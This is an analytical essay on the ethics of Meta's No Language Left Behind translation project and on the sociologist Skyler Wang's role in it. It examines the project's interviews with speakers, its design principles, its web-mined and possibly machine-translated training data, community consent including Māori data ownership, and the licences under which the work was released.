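# Skyler Wang and the ethics of Meta's No Language Left Behind translation project

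## The translation project and Skyler Wang's part in it

No Language Left Behind (NLLB) is a machine translation project of Meta, the company that owns Facebook and WhatsApp. In July 2022 its researchers released NLLB-200, a single model that translates text between any two of about 200 languages, many of which existing services handled badly or not at all. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes the work in more than 190 pages. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) is a much shorter, peer-reviewed account published in *Nature*. The same 38 people signed both. Most of them worked on data, software or linguistics. Skyler Wang, a sociologist, worked on the part of the project concerned with what speakers of neglected languages wanted from machine translation and how it might affect them.

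At the launch, Meta AI said it aimed to provide good machine translation for most of the world's languages, so that people could connect today and "be part of the metaverse of tomorrow", the virtual world that Meta was then planning. The research team described the aim in terms of fairness. Widely available systems covered around 130 languages in 2022, and nearly all the progress of the previous decades had been in languages such as English, French, German and Russian. Speakers of Assamese, Ligurian or Kinyarwanda had benefited much less. Costa-jussà and colleagues blame past investment, research norms, the priorities of organisations and Western-centrism. They also identify a technical cause, which the others make worse. Modern translation models need huge numbers of example translations, and few exist for languages in which few people have published online. The team called a language "low-resource"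 if it had fewer than one million publicly available example sentences paired with translations. About 64% of websites are in English, though only about 26% of internet users speak it.

A translation model learns from bitext, which is sentences in one language paired with their translations in another. For many low-resource languages the existing bitext was mostly Bible translation, so the team mined the web for more. A classifier first sorted web text by language. An encoder then turned each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning got similar numbers, whatever their language. The software divided the similarity of two sentences by their average similarity to their four nearest neighbours in the other language, which filtered out generic sentences that resemble many others. It usually counted a ratio above 1.06 as a translation match. Mining produced over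 1.1 billion new sentence pairs for 148 languages. The team combined these with older bitext and NLLB-Seed, a small set that it paid professional translators to write for 39 languages, and used them to train NLLB-200, a model with 54.5 billion parameters. For testing, the team built FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences translated by people into about 200 languages. NLLB-200 handles 202 languages, so there are 202 × 201 = 40,602 translation directions to test. The usual score is BLEU, which measures how many runs of one to four words a machine translation shares with a human one and penalises output that is too short. The project's best-known result, an average improvement of 44% over earlier systems, is measured in BLEU.

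### Wang's posts and credits

Wang joined the project while he was a doctoral candidate in sociology at the University of California, Berkeley. His dissertation was about the sharing economy, particularly how payment and gift-giving shape the way users treat each other. In an October seminar talk, *From Human to Social-Centric Tech & AI*, Wang (2022) drew on his research for NLLB. The biography printed with the abstract lists him as "Visiting Sociologist" at Meta AI.

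Wang took his doctorate in 2023 and was at McGill University in Montreal by late 2024, when he published an article under that affiliation. Two versions of his McGill faculty profile, *Skyler Wang*, give different titles for his job at Meta. The earlier version gives "AI Sociologist" in FAIR, Meta's research laboratory. The version online in September 2026 gives "Research Scientist" and lists the Meta job as a past position. By then he was an assistant professor at McGill and a research scientist at the company Handshake AI. Neither version gives the years he worked at Meta.

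Wang continued to work with Meta after he left. *No language left behind*, a university news story in the McGill Reporter, describes him as part of a team working alongside Meta's researchers. The story is about SeamlessM4T, Meta's later model for translating speech as well as text. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a Meta speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages and lists Wang as a core contributor affiliated with McGill. He was therefore still working with Meta in November 2025, apparently as an outside academic.

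Wang's own work on NLLB is harder to establish. The best evidence is his entry in the list of contributions at the end of the 2022 report. According to it, he "helped design and conducted interview studies to understand the impact of translation" and "advised research on ethics of translation and development of models". The second phrase could mean that he advised on the ethics of developing models, or on developing the models themselves. Given his training, the first reading seems much more likely.

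Four other people have ethics in their entries:

- Al Youngblood "designed and conducted interview studies" on the impact of translation on people, and worked on ethics research.
- Marta Costa-jussà worked on ethics research, alongside her analysis of toxic output and the documentation sheets for the data and models.
- Shannon Spruit advised ethics research on the creation of translation models.
- Christophe Ropers, the lead linguist, has "ethics" as the last item in a longer entry.

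On this wording Youngblood designed the interviews and Wang helped, though a verb in a credits list is thin evidence for who led what. The team also warns that it mentions each person only once even though many contributed to several areas, so the list is incomplete by its own account. It has no heading for ethics, either. Wang, Youngblood, Spruit and Costa-jussà all appear under "Evaluation", next to the people who ran the translation tests. (Jeff Wang, the product manager, who led the collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation, is someone else.)

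Wang is one of the first 14 authors, who are listed alphabetically and whom the team describes as equal contributors, so the author order doesn't show how much he contributed. McGill calls NLLB his "co-developed project", which is fair if it isn't taken to mean that he ran it.

Wang's own position is easier to establish because he has published it under his own name. In the 2022 talk he argued that "human-centric" technology was too narrow a goal and that developers should also think about communities, relations between groups, culture and institutions. He used NLLB as a case, discussing the strengths and limitations of its community-based approach, and called the integration of social science into AI "an imperative far from realized". Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024) developed this idea at length in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, using ChatGPT as the example.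 They criticized AI developers for collecting feedback from individual users and assuming that what suits the individual suits society. A student may be satisfied with a chatbot's answers, but developers can't learn from user ratings whether the chatbot has changed what a degree is worth or which students teachers catch for plagiarism. Wang and his colleagues therefore want developers to study groups and institutions too, over longer periods, and to include people who never use the system.

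The title of the 2022 report includes "human-centered", a term Wang was arguing against three months later. However, the discussion of social impact near the report's end is largely about communities and unequal effects within them. The report does not credit individual passages, so this focus may reflect Wang's influence, but Youngblood, Spruit or others could just as well have written the discussion.

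### The expected gains and the social risks

That discussion, in section 9, opens by cautioning that measuring NLLB's social impact would take a systematic framework and a long-term perspective. Costa-jussà and colleagues had neither in July 2022, when the model was new, so the rest of the section describes the effects they expected.

The team expects the greatest benefits in education. Students and teachers who work in a low-resource language could use books, research articles and archives they cannot read now. Outside school, speakers could follow foreign news, social media and Wikipedia. People whose languages already had machine translation would also benefit, because better translations are easier to understand. The most ambitious hope is for culture. Translation in both directions would let writers publish in a minority language and still reach outsiders, which might encourage more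 people to write in it. Over time, the team suggests, this could help revive some languages and weaken Western dominance over what counts as knowledge.

All of this is plausible, but nearly all of it depends on the translations being good enough for their purpose. A rough translation may be enough to get the gist of a news story but is much less useful in a chemistry textbook.

The translation and greater online participation that benefit a language group also make it more visible, and so easier to watch and censor. The group may also become more exposed to misinformation, scams and hate speech, presumably because outsiders can now write to its members in a language those members trust.

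The model is meant to narrow the gap between English speakers and everyone else, but it might widen gaps within a community. People with technical know-how will get more out of it than people without, and the team expects this divide to follow age, education, income and whether someone lives in the countryside. Places with poor internet access could also fall further behind places with good access.

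The team's last concern is about the project itself. It writes that as translation efforts reach more languages, researchers will meet vulnerable communities that do not want technology organisations with few ties to them to "capitalize on their languages". It recommends building relationships with local institutions and community members and learning what they need. That is good advice when a community is undecided, but Section 9 has no procedure for when a community refuses.

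### What the team proposed, and who would have to do it

Some of the remedies were up to Meta. The team promised to develop toolkits and give grants to under-resourced laboratories, because it recognised that a free model is of little use to researchers without the computers to run it. It also planned to support scientists who wanted to adapt the models. It mentioned long-term interviews and fieldwork with speakers, and partnerships with research groups already interested in the subject. Meta could fund all of this, although the partnerships also required other groups to agree. Section 9 gives no budget or deadline for any of these promises.

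The team proposes a technical approach to hate speech and scams. Most software for detecting harmful text works in one language, and NLLB might extend it to others. A moderator could, for example, translate a suspicious post into English and run an English detector on it. Meta could do this on its own platforms, but other companies would have to do it on theirs. Any translation errors would carry over into the detector's input, so the method will tend to protect people worst in the languages that NLLB-200 translates worst. The team calls such tools a "first defense" and says that long-term investment in fighting online abuse and improving online literacy has to accompany them, but it does not say who should invest.

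None of the proposed remedies specifically addresses surveillance or censorship. The detection tools do not help with either and could make both worse, because software that can find hate speech in a minority language can also be used to find dissent in that language.

Correcting the unequal gains within communities depends almost entirely on people outside the project. Costa-jussà and colleagues call for policy on education, internet access and digital literacy, and describe NLLB as one piece of "a massive puzzle". They are surely right that a translation model cannot provide internet access or teach people to read. But Meta released the model without waiting for the governments and other institutions that would have to remedy one of its most predictable harms.

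### From the 2022 report to the *Nature* paper

The conclusion of the *Nature* paper is recognisably a shortened version of section 9 of the 2022 text. It repeats, in much the same words, the hopes for education, for access to news and Wikipedia, and for minority cultures. It also repeats the wish for teams with more humanities scholars and social scientists and with a wider range of race, gender and cultural identities. Like the 2022 text, it ends with an appeal for policy on education, internet access and digital literacy.

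The main text does not describe the interviews with speakers or set out the four guiding principles that the team drew partly from them. It also omits the promise of grants and the discussion of surveillance, censorship, scams and unequal gains. The only harm it discusses at length is added toxicity, meaning offensive words in a translation that have no counterpart in the original. This is a fault in the output that engineers can count and filter. Costa-jussà and colleagues refer readers to numbered sections of the 2022 report only for technical matters such as language identification or scoring.

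Limited space explains a good part of this. The printed article is six pages long, and the team refers readers to its eleven-part supplementary information for some of the model's limitations. The journal also published the peer review file and the details of author contributions separately. The comparison therefore holds only for the main texts. Even so, the team had room for about a page on social impact and used it to discuss the benefits.

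The only sign of Wang in the shorter version is a citation of the 2023 preprint of his article with Cooper and Eby, which did not exist when the first report came out. The team cites it when arguing that machine translation needs scholars with different kinds of training.

Some of the wording changed too. The 2024 abstract made the terms of release more specific by adding "non-commercial use". By then the team also had early evidence to report, usage figures from Wikipedia editors. It also stated one of its earlier hopes as fact. In 2022 the team wrote that NLLB "could motivate" more people to write in low-resource languages and share their culture, but in 2024 it wrote that access to machine translation "motivates" them to do so, without citing a study in that sentence.

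## Who speaks for a language community: the interviews and the principles drawn from them

The *Nature* paper omits the interviews, but the 2022 report includes them near the start, before nearly all the engineering. Costa-jussà and colleagues present them as a foundation for the project's priorities, so it matters how much say speakers had.

A developer can involve the speakers of a language in several ways. Consultation here means asking people for their views before deciding, while staying free to disregard the answers. Representation means that the people who answer can stand for the rest of the community, because it chose them or they resemble it closely enough. In shared decision-making, speakers help make the decision and can refuse. Representation and power don't always go together. A random sample of speakers might represent a community very well but have no power, and an activist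 with a veto might represent nobody else.

### The 44 interviews

The team, including Wang, interviewed 44 native speakers of low-resource languages by video, for an hour and a half on average. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewers prepared topics but could follow up on anything the speakers raised. They asked how people used their languages, how they valued translation and how developers should build it. The team recorded and transcribed two-thirds of the interviews, and two researchers took notes on the rest. The team then coded the answers, labelling passages by subject to find recurring themes.

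The interviewees were 23 to 58 years old and together spoke 36 languages, 12 mainly from Africa, 8 from South America, 7 from Asia, 5 from North America and 4 from Europe. Most were immigrants living in the United States or Europe. Seventeen (39%) were tech workers, though the team describes this share as "about a third".

The interviews covered 44 people and 36 languages. If each person spoke for one language, at least 28 of those languages had only one interviewee. Costa-jussà and colleagues count three times as many low-resource as high-resource languages in NLLB-200, which makes about 150 low-resource languages, and roughly three-quarters or more of these had no interviewee.

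The team consulted the interviewees but describes no vote, veto or other point at which they approved anything. It calls the study "exploratory" and doesn't explain how it found them. Forty-four long interviews are a respectable number for discovering what kinds of concern exist, but they can't establish how common each concern is among millions of speakers.

### What the speakers wanted

Nearly all the interviewees called their native language a foundation of their identity, although many also spoke fluent English. More than half feared that their native language would become endangered without a sustained effort to promote it. Some blamed culture, saying that people who spend their time on YouTube and Facebook drift towards content in the big languages, and books and films in the smaller ones lose their audience. Others blamed economics, saying that English leads to better jobs and so draws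 resources away from local languages.

Many interviewees saw translation as part of the remedy. An Igbo speaker hoped it would help more people write about their culture in Igbo, and that Wikipedia would let others learn about its history. Another thought outside readers would encourage local writers to write more.

Most interviewees were comfortable with existing services' coverage of their languages, and a few said that being included made them feel seen. A Moroccan Arabic speaker was less satisfied, arguing that full support for Arabic has to include its different varieties, because otherwise developers end up favouring one form over another. Languages written in two scripts, such as Banjar and Kanuri, raise the same problem.

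Complaints about quality were much more common. A Bhojpuri speaker found that correcting a commercial system's output took longer than translating by hand. Another interviewee asked only for something reasonably usable, even if it wasn't perfect. A few had come across crude or toxic translations.

The stakes also varied with where people lived. A Tigrinya speaker pointed out that less than 20% of Ethiopians had internet access and that poor translation restricted even those who had it. In Ethiopia, language can keep people out of education and work. Most interviewees expected people with technical skills to gain the most. One recalled that older people had depended on younger relatives for translated health information during the Covid-19 pandemic. The warnings about scams and unequal gains in section 9 follow these answers closely, so the interviews visibly shaped the team's thinking on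 this point.

The team reports nearly all of this as "many", "most" or "a few", so readers can't tell whether a given worry came from three people or thirty. Nobody in the published account objects to Meta translating their language. That is not very informative, because people who distrusted the company would presumably have been less willing to give it a 90-minute interview.

### Can migrants and tech workers speak for people at home?

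Costa-jussà and colleagues concede that immigrants may not fully capture how their communities back home feel, but they argue that migrants keep cultural ties with home through online media and other channels. To support this, they cite migration scholars and "strong evidence" from the interviews, but they do not present that evidence.

These ties are real, but migrants' needs can still differ from those of people at home. A fluent English speaker in California, for example, doesn't need machine translation to read medical advice in English. Migrants also have their own translation problems. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites interview studies in which translation apps failed migrant workers in India and immigrants in the United States, with serious effects on their daily lives.

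Wang's own research complicates the premise. McGill University lists a 2022 article of his on how international students change the sexual attitudes of people who stay behind. Such influence passes through the ties the team describes, but it requires that the students' attitudes have come to differ from those at home. To support its premise, the team would have needed to ask, for example, Tigrinya speakers in Ethiopia and abroad the same questions and find similar answers.

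The team also presents distance from home as an advantage. It cites research suggesting that people in countries with less technology tend to be more hopeful about it, and argues that migrants, who have heard more criticism, could have "a more balanced outlook". This is in tension with the argument about ties, because if migrants are more critical than people at home, they are less typical of them. Both claims can hold if the interviewees are treated as informants, who know a community well and can point out dangers it may have missed. Using them this way is reasonable, but someone else then has to say what the community wants.

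People who stay in their home countries can be wary too. For *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025), Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues surveyed native speakers across Indonesia, a country with more than 700 local languages. Their most pressing need was to overcome language barriers, particularly through machine translation and better search, which agrees with what Meta's interviewees wanted. The respondents were enthusiastic but also worried about privacy, bias and the use of public data to train AI. The survey came out after more than two years of public argument about chatbots, so it can't show what people thought in 2022. Still, Meta's team lacked this kind of evidence from people living in their home countries, which it could have compared with the migrants' answers.

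In 2022 the team defended a sample made up largely of migrants partly by citing a study of attitudes to AI in India. In a 2024 article, Wang, Cooper and Eby cite the same study to warn that some marginalised communities may be optimistic about technology in ways that affect how they judge its risks. They conclude that developers need ways of engaging communities with a range of views.

The defence of the tech workers is the weakest. Costa-jussà and colleagues accept that insiders tend to be optimistic about technology, but suggest that familiarity could also make them reflective. As evidence, they point out that many participants talked about risks as well as benefits. They don't say whether those participants were among the 17 tech workers or the other 27 interviewees. They could have checked this by comparing the two groups' answers in the interviews they already had.

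The limited outside evidence points mildly the other way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines social media posts about machine translation by AI developers, professional translators, language learners and language service companies. The developers treated quality and reliability as technical problems, while the other groups cared more about trust, saved time and social issues. This doesn't refute the team, because a tech worker talking about a native language in a long interview may well think more broadly than a developer posting online.

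Community-led projects can also draw their contributors from a narrow group. Awal, a platform launched in 2024, invites speakers of Tamazight, the Berber language of North Africa, to contribute translations and recordings. Öktem and Boudichat (2025) report in *Awal* that many people welcomed the platform but that most contributions came from linguists and activists. After 18 months, it had collected 6,421 translation pairs and three hours of speech. Many speakers lacked confidence in writing the language, and its standard form is still unsettled. Meta's reliance on educated people abroad was therefore partly a shortcut, but it also reflected a problem that anyone in this field would face.

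### From the interviews to the four principles

The team took its framework from Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman set out in the 1990s. In this approach, technology favours some values and people over others, so designers should find out whom a system will affect and what those people care about, and let the answers shape the design. The people affected include direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, whom it affects whether or not they use it. The Bhojpuri speaker correcting machine output is a direct stakeholder. An older person who gets translated health advice from a relative is an indirect one. The team heard about such people mostly from others; its oldest interviewee was 58.

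Costa-jussà and colleagues combined the interviews with the literature on responsible AI and arrived at four principles:

1. Put the needs of underserved communities first.
2. Share the work through open-sourcing.
3. Use an interdisciplinary team.
4. Be reflexive, which means examining one's own judgments and documenting how one reached them.

The interviews support these principles to different degrees. The first is close to what the speakers asked for, though the team goes further and says it wants to "redistribute power and resources" to underserved communities. A free translation model is a resource, but it is harder to see what power the interviewees received. To support the second, open-sourcing, the team says that speakers "across the board" wanted transparency, but its account of the findings gives no example. A speaker could also want Meta to be open about its methods without wanting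 it to give the model to everyone. The third draws on an interviewee who said that translation was a human matter and not just a coding problem. The team doesn't tie the fourth to any particular interview.

The interviews most clearly shaped the team's engineering in its work for Wikipedia. Because interviewees had often talked about access to information online, the team built special models for Content Translation, a tool that Wikipedia editors use to turn an existing article into a draft in another language. NLLB-200 was too big to respond quickly enough, so the team trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters, adapted it to Wikipedia and had it translate large amounts of Wikipedia text. The team then trained a model of about 500 million parameters on those translations. On average, this smaller model scored slightly higher than the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

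The small model translated from English, French and Spanish into 25 languages that the tool did not yet cover or handled badly, plus a few other pairs. It did not translate from those 25 languages back into English. It could therefore help editors add articles to a Wikipedia in an underserved language, but it could not help outsiders read what that Wikipedia's editors had written. The Igbo speaker had hoped for both. NLLB-200 itself translates in both directions.

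The team also used Wikipedia to choose languages. It started from the 101 languages of an earlier test set and listed more than 250 candidates, beginning with every language that had a presence on Wikipedia. It justified this by citing Wikipedia's importance to speakers. The method is practical, but it favors languages whose speakers are already active online.

The finished model matches the Moroccan Arabic speaker's concern just as closely. It covers eight varieties of Arabic besides the modern standard and offers several languages in two scripts. The team doesn't cite the interviews here, so it may have planned this anyway. Translation quality also varied among the Arabic varieties. In tests of six, not including Moroccan, translation from English scored 36.7 on a variant of BLEU for Najdi and 11.8 for Mesopotamian, though the Najdi test sentences are almost identical to standard Arabic.

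### Wang's argument for looking beyond individuals

Wang later objected to judging a technology's effect on society by individual reactions. He does not direct this objection at NLLB, but it also applies to the project's 44 interviews, because defending them relies on much the same inference from individuals to the groups they belong to.

In the "social-centered" approach of Wang and colleagues, developers look at how a machine changes dealings between people, such as employers and employees, and between people and institutions such as courts. One example in their 2024 article is Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal, when he was the whistleblower. This could have harmed Hood even if he had never used ChatGPT, and a survey of satisfied users would have missed him. Wang and colleagues also ask who could afford to hire lawyers,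 as he did. Averaging benefits and harms would hide the difference between people who can and people who can't.

The article, whose 2023 preprint also had Eun Seo Jo as an author, proposes a procedure too. Social scientists and community members would join at the start, when they can still question whether the planned system is the right one. The developer would then test the system among the people it is likely to affect most, somewhat as in a drug trial, and researchers would track its effects for years after the full release.

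NLLB did part of this by involving a sociologist and asking interviewees about the place of languages in people's lives as well as about software. Costa-jussà and colleagues worked with Wikipedia volunteers, whom they thank for feedback, and this is the closest thing to a trial that they describe.

Wang and his co-authors acknowledge a weakness in their proposal, which is that researchers would still decide which communities to involve and on what terms. They want laboratories to give social scientists real power over planning, data and modelling, and they accept that all this would slow AI development. But giving sociologists a vote inside Meta would not give speakers a vote. Wang later told the McGill Reporter that the translation team was "very conscious about not wanting to be overbearing", and the article describes him working with speakers to find out their needs. This consultation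 is considerate, but it leaves the decisions with the developers.

### What Indigenous speakers said about permission and ownership

Other researchers asked about those decisions directly. In *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023) surveyed 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous communities in the Americas, including Quechua, Nahua and Zapotec speakers. Manuel Mager, the first author, belongs to an Indigenous community in Mexico. Much of the study was closer to a questionnaire than to Meta's long conversations, with 12 questions and room for comments. All but one person answered in Spanish. The researchers also individually interviewed a Mixe activist and a Chatino linguist.

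This sample is smaller and covers one part of the world, but its members have roles in their communities that most of Meta's interviewees apparently lacked. It is also biased, since activists and teachers care about their languages more than most people do. The researchers found participants through project websites, social media and existing contacts. Mager and colleagues state that the participants do not necessarily speak for their communities.

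On the value of translation the two studies agree. A strong majority of the 22 thought that a system for their language would be beneficial, and they too worried about quality and about the loss of local varieties. The questions about control produced much less agreement:

- **Sharing the language with outsiders:** 77.3% said that their community had no restrictions, so some communities did.
- **Owning the data:** 29.4% favoured the community, 20.6% the speakers who took part and 17% the outside researchers. One person complained that academics and libraries held recordings that their own people could not get at.
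- **Publishing an experimental system:** opinion split about 55% to 45% in favour. Opponents feared that learners would pick up mistakes.

Some participants also said nobody should machine-translate certain material, such as sacred songs. Others valued their language because outsiders could not understand them when they spoke it at home or in community meetings. Meta's published findings contain nothing similar. The most likely reasons are that the team asked different questions and spoke mostly to people who lived far from such meetings.

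Meta's team took speakers' enthusiasm as encouragement to build a model for everyone and release it, while Mager and colleagues concluded from it that researchers should work closely with each community and settle who owns the data before starting. They hold that consultation includes negotiation and mutual agreement, which makes it a form of shared decision-making, and the 44 interviews fall well short of that.

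The standard set by Mager and colleagues is demanding for a model of 200 languages. They admit that some communities have no central authority to ask, and the difficulty grows with a community's size. No assembly could give or withhold permission on behalf of every Igbo speaker. The standard suits small communities with their own governing bodies much better, but a sample of 44 people spread over 36 languages is most likely to miss those communities.

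## Consent, data sourcing and the terms of open release

Mager and colleagues say researchers should settle who owns the data before they start. Meta's team mostly gathered its data without doing this first. It collected billions of sentences already on the web, and its account mentions no attempt to contact the people who wrote them.

Whether Meta had permission to use a text depends on what counts as permission. The weakest standard requires only that the text be publicly available online. A stronger one requires the writer or translator to consent to the particular use. A newspaper, for example, may publish an article for its readers without agreeing to let a company train software on it. Some communities also claim authority over their language as a whole, which could override an individual speaker's consent. A translator may be willing to sell sentences to a company that other speakers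 of the language don't want to work with.

### Where the text came from

Costa-jussà and colleagues began with translated sentence pairs that others had published. Many languages had few; Māori, for example, had 45,000. The team then mined Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, and ParaCrawl, a European collection of web text, for more pairs, starting with 107.9 billion paragraphs. Mining produced 761 million pairs with English on one side and 302 million between other languages. (The sum is 1.06 billion, slightly below the "over 1.1 billion" the team reports.) For Māori, it produced 3.2 million pairs, about 70 times what had existed, and raised a test system's BLEU score for translation into English from 5.6 to 20.5.

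The team also made synthetic pairs by back-translation. It had a model translate ordinary text into another language, then trained a new model to produce the original human sentence from the machine translation. The new model thus learned to write natural text even from clumsy input. This meant people's writing could contribute to the model even if nobody had ever translated it.

Finally, professional translators produced NLLB-Seed from 6,193 English Wikipedia sentences. The set has 43 versions, counting second scripts, for a total of about 266,000 sentence pairs. The team mined roughly 4,000 pairs for each of these, so people who had knowingly written for a translation dataset supplied a tiny part of the new data.

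The team did show some restraint by leaving out languages with extremely few native speakers. It wrote that it did not "feel comfortable" including them without a proper plan for understanding those communities' needs and the risks to them. But the team made this decision on the communities' behalf. The number of speakers is also a poor guide to whether people object, since some of the best-known objectors speak Māori, which the team included.

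### A crawled page and a paid translator

An Amharic news page passes the weakest test because anyone can open it. The team released the mined sentences with a data card, a form that documents a dataset's sources and flaws. The card lists only the writers of the crawled websites as producers of the text, and neither it nor the model card for NLLB-200 mentions their consent. The team warns in the data card that the text may include personal, sensitive or toxic material, and in the model card that its cleaning may not have removed all personal information.

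The team released information on where to find the mined sentences, with a script that retrieves them from the original crawl files, rather than republishing the sentences themselves. Copyright, where it applies, stays with the authors or publishers, and the team asks users to respect the original licences. This approach treats writers better than copying their text into a new dataset would. It also gives them a partial remedy, because Common Crawl responds to takedown notices, and a page it has deleted will be missing when someone next rebuilds the data. But the writer first has to learn that the page was in the crawl, and deleting it there doesn't change a model already trained on it.

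The NLLB-Seed translators at least knew they were doing a job. Agencies vetted them, and they had to take a test every 18 months. They also had to be native speakers with advanced English and at least two years' experience. The data card lists these requirements but not the rates of pay. It also doesn't mention whether the translators knew their sentences would train a Meta model, or that others could reuse them. They may well have known, since a professional would normally have seen some kind of contract. In their acknowledgements, Costa-jussà and colleagues thank the translators as a group, partly for "teaching us about their native languages".

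Even a well-paid and well-informed translator can consent only to the use of their own work. A Sicilian translator, for example, cannot consent on behalf of other Sicilians.

### Who wrote the Amharic?

A crawled page may have no Amharic writer who could be asked for consent. In *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing*, Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru (2023) traced the Amharic sentences in the mined Amharic–English pairs to their source websites. They found addresses for 7,946,698 sentences, 49% of the total. Eight websites supplied 1,577,139 of these, or 19.84%. The largest, econologie.com, supplied 541,114. Others included Rayhaber, hosted in Turkey, and Martech Zone, hosted in the United States.

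The researchers say that none of the eight sites has any Amharic written by people. They infer that the sentences came from a system such as Google Translate, which the sites used to offer their pages in more languages. A model trained on such text learns to imitate the Amharic output of another translation system.

Hadgu and colleagues judged the websites rather than testing the sentences, and they don't explain how they ruled out human translators at each site. Foreign hosting is weak evidence by itself, because many genuine Amharic publishers could use servers abroad. Hadgu and Azunre also build competing translation systems, which gives them both the knowledge and a motive to find fault. Still, the inference is convincing, because six of the eight addresses contain "am", the code for Amharic, as one would expect if software had generated a copy of the site for each language. It would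 also be remarkable if people had written half a million Amharic sentences for Econologie.

The 19.84% is a share of the sentences with addresses. The eight sites account for just under 10% of all the Amharic sentences, but the total share of machine translation could be much higher, because the researchers judged only those sites.

Costa-jussà and colleagues had already warned that the mined data probably contained machine translation. They were reassured that commercial services didn't yet cover most of their languages, but Amharic already had commercial translation. The audit's findings on language labels were more favorable to Meta. A separate language identification tool classified only 1.2% of the sentences labelled Amharic, 2% of those labelled Tigrinya and 3.2% of those labelled Afaan Oromo as not being in the expected language.

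The missing addresses also matter for consent. According to the data card, each sentence comes with a record of its source address, but the released files leave that field unused for text from collections other than Common Crawl, which probably explains many of the gaps. Nobody can ask a sentence's writer for permission if its source is unknown. If a machine translated the page, the original author, writing in Turkish or English, may not know that an Amharic version exists, and Amharic speakers had no part in writing the sentences used to train a model in their language.

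The same researchers suspect, with less evidence, that some of FLORES-200, the test set, came from Google Translate. They list five Amharic sentences that Google Translate turns into the test set's English word for word, and they think such matches are highly unlikely to arise by chance. They have also seen annotators at their own companies start from Google Translate and edit the result. But they had not yet measured how common the matches were, and they acknowledge they can't be certain.

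The English sentences in FLORES-200 are the originals, so an exact match shows only that Google Translate could recover the original English from the Amharic. Very literal, machine-made Amharic would make this easy, but so would a version of Google Translate that had already trained on the test set, most of which is public.

The team does concede in an appendix that professional translators usually begin with machine translation and then edit it, and it gives this as a likely reason for Google's high scores in some well-resourced languages. If translators did this for Amharic, it would have put NLLB-200 at a disadvantage against Google and made FLORES-200 a worse record of how people write Amharic.

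### When a community objects

Costa-jussà and colleagues end their account of mining by arguing that access to data is different from ownership, which "ultimately belongs to the speakers of these languages". They report that many interviewees thought sharing access might be a necessary sacrifice for better technology. They cite the Kaitiakitanga License of Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, as an example of speakers' ownership. *Kaitiakitanga* roughly means guardianship.

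Te Hiku gathered Māori recordings and built its own speech recognition system from them. Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that large technology companies then tried to buy rights to the data and Te Hiku refused. Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku said the authorities had beaten grandparents for speaking Māori, and objected that companies now wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service". In an article by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, Jones compares data to the land Māori lost. The article also describes an American translation company that asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings, which Te Hiku's team saw as "indigenous data theft". Te Hiku's own article, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, connects guardianship and control over data with Māori self-determination.

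Nothing in the team's account suggests that it used Te Hiku's recordings, so it may not have breached the licence. The citation is still uncomfortable, because in section 9 the team wrote as if researchers would meet resistant communities later, as they added languages, when Māori was already in NLLB-200. The team's discussion of ownership mentions no approach to Te Hiku or any other Māori body. Owners can normally refuse or set conditions, so calling speakers the owners of their language data means little if they can do neither.

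Māori opinions differ. A speaker quoted in Te Ao Māori News' *Can AI help keep te reo alive?* (2025) argues that companies already have the language and that nobody can own it, because "it's not a property right". This is a serious objection to community authority. Te Hiku can decide what happens to its archive, but its right to decide for a Māori blogger who wants good translation software is much less clear. A veto would also have achieved little, since Google or Microsoft already offered Māori translation.

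Consultation may be the best available substitute for permission for Amharic, which is as hard to license as Igbo, a language with some 32 million native speakers. It would have to include likely objectors, whom the 44 interviews probably missed. Where an organisation has already published its terms, consultation is a poor substitute, because the developer can ask the organisation for permission.

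Better consent procedures would not satisfy every critic. Bird (2024), in *Must NLP be Extractive?*, questions the plan to extend language technology to ever more languages. (NLP is natural language processing, which includes machine translation.) He argues that about 500 languages have institutional support, while the other 6,500 are oral vernaculars whose speakers use a shared "contact language" with outsiders. He would build translation and speech recognition for the contact languages and approach the vernaculars differently. He describes an Indigenous community where local people reshaped an extractive project to fit their own priorities, which centred on relationships.

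Bird's criticism applies less to NLLB than the project's name suggests. The team excluded languages that are mainly oral or have no written standard, and Bird's argument gives no reason to avoid translating Amharic. The criticism applies much more strongly to Meta's later work on speech.

### Downloadable, open source or usable

In 2022 the team wrote that it would "open source" everything in the project. In *Nature*, Costa-jussà and colleagues described it all as freely available "for non-commercial use". These descriptions conflict, because open source normally means anyone may use and adapt something for any purpose, including business. The licences in the 2022 cards show that neither description fits everything in the project.

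| What the team released | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | CC BY-NC | Not allowed |
| NLLB-Seed | CC BY-SA | Allowed, with credit, if adaptations carry the same licence |
| Multi-domain translations of World Health Organization text | CC BY-SA | Allowed on the same terms |
| Multi-domain translations of news, chat and other health text | CC BY-NC | Not allowed |
| Index of mined sentences and script for rebuilding them | CC BY-NC | Not allowed; the web text keeps its own terms |
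| Mining software | "Open source license" | Allowed, if the term has its usual meaning |

NLLB-200 can therefore be downloaded, but it is not open source in the usual sense. The *Nature* wording is accurate for the model but too strict for NLLB-Seed, which a company may use in a product.

There is a good case for releasing as much as possible, because outsiders can inspect the work, as Hadgu and colleagues did, and other researchers needn't repeat it. Costa-jussà and colleagues argue for release partly on environmental grounds. By their estimates, the project used about 650,000 hours of processor time and caused 104 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions before offsets. Training the final model took only 8% of that. Someone who downloads the model also avoids repeating the data mining and failed experiments.

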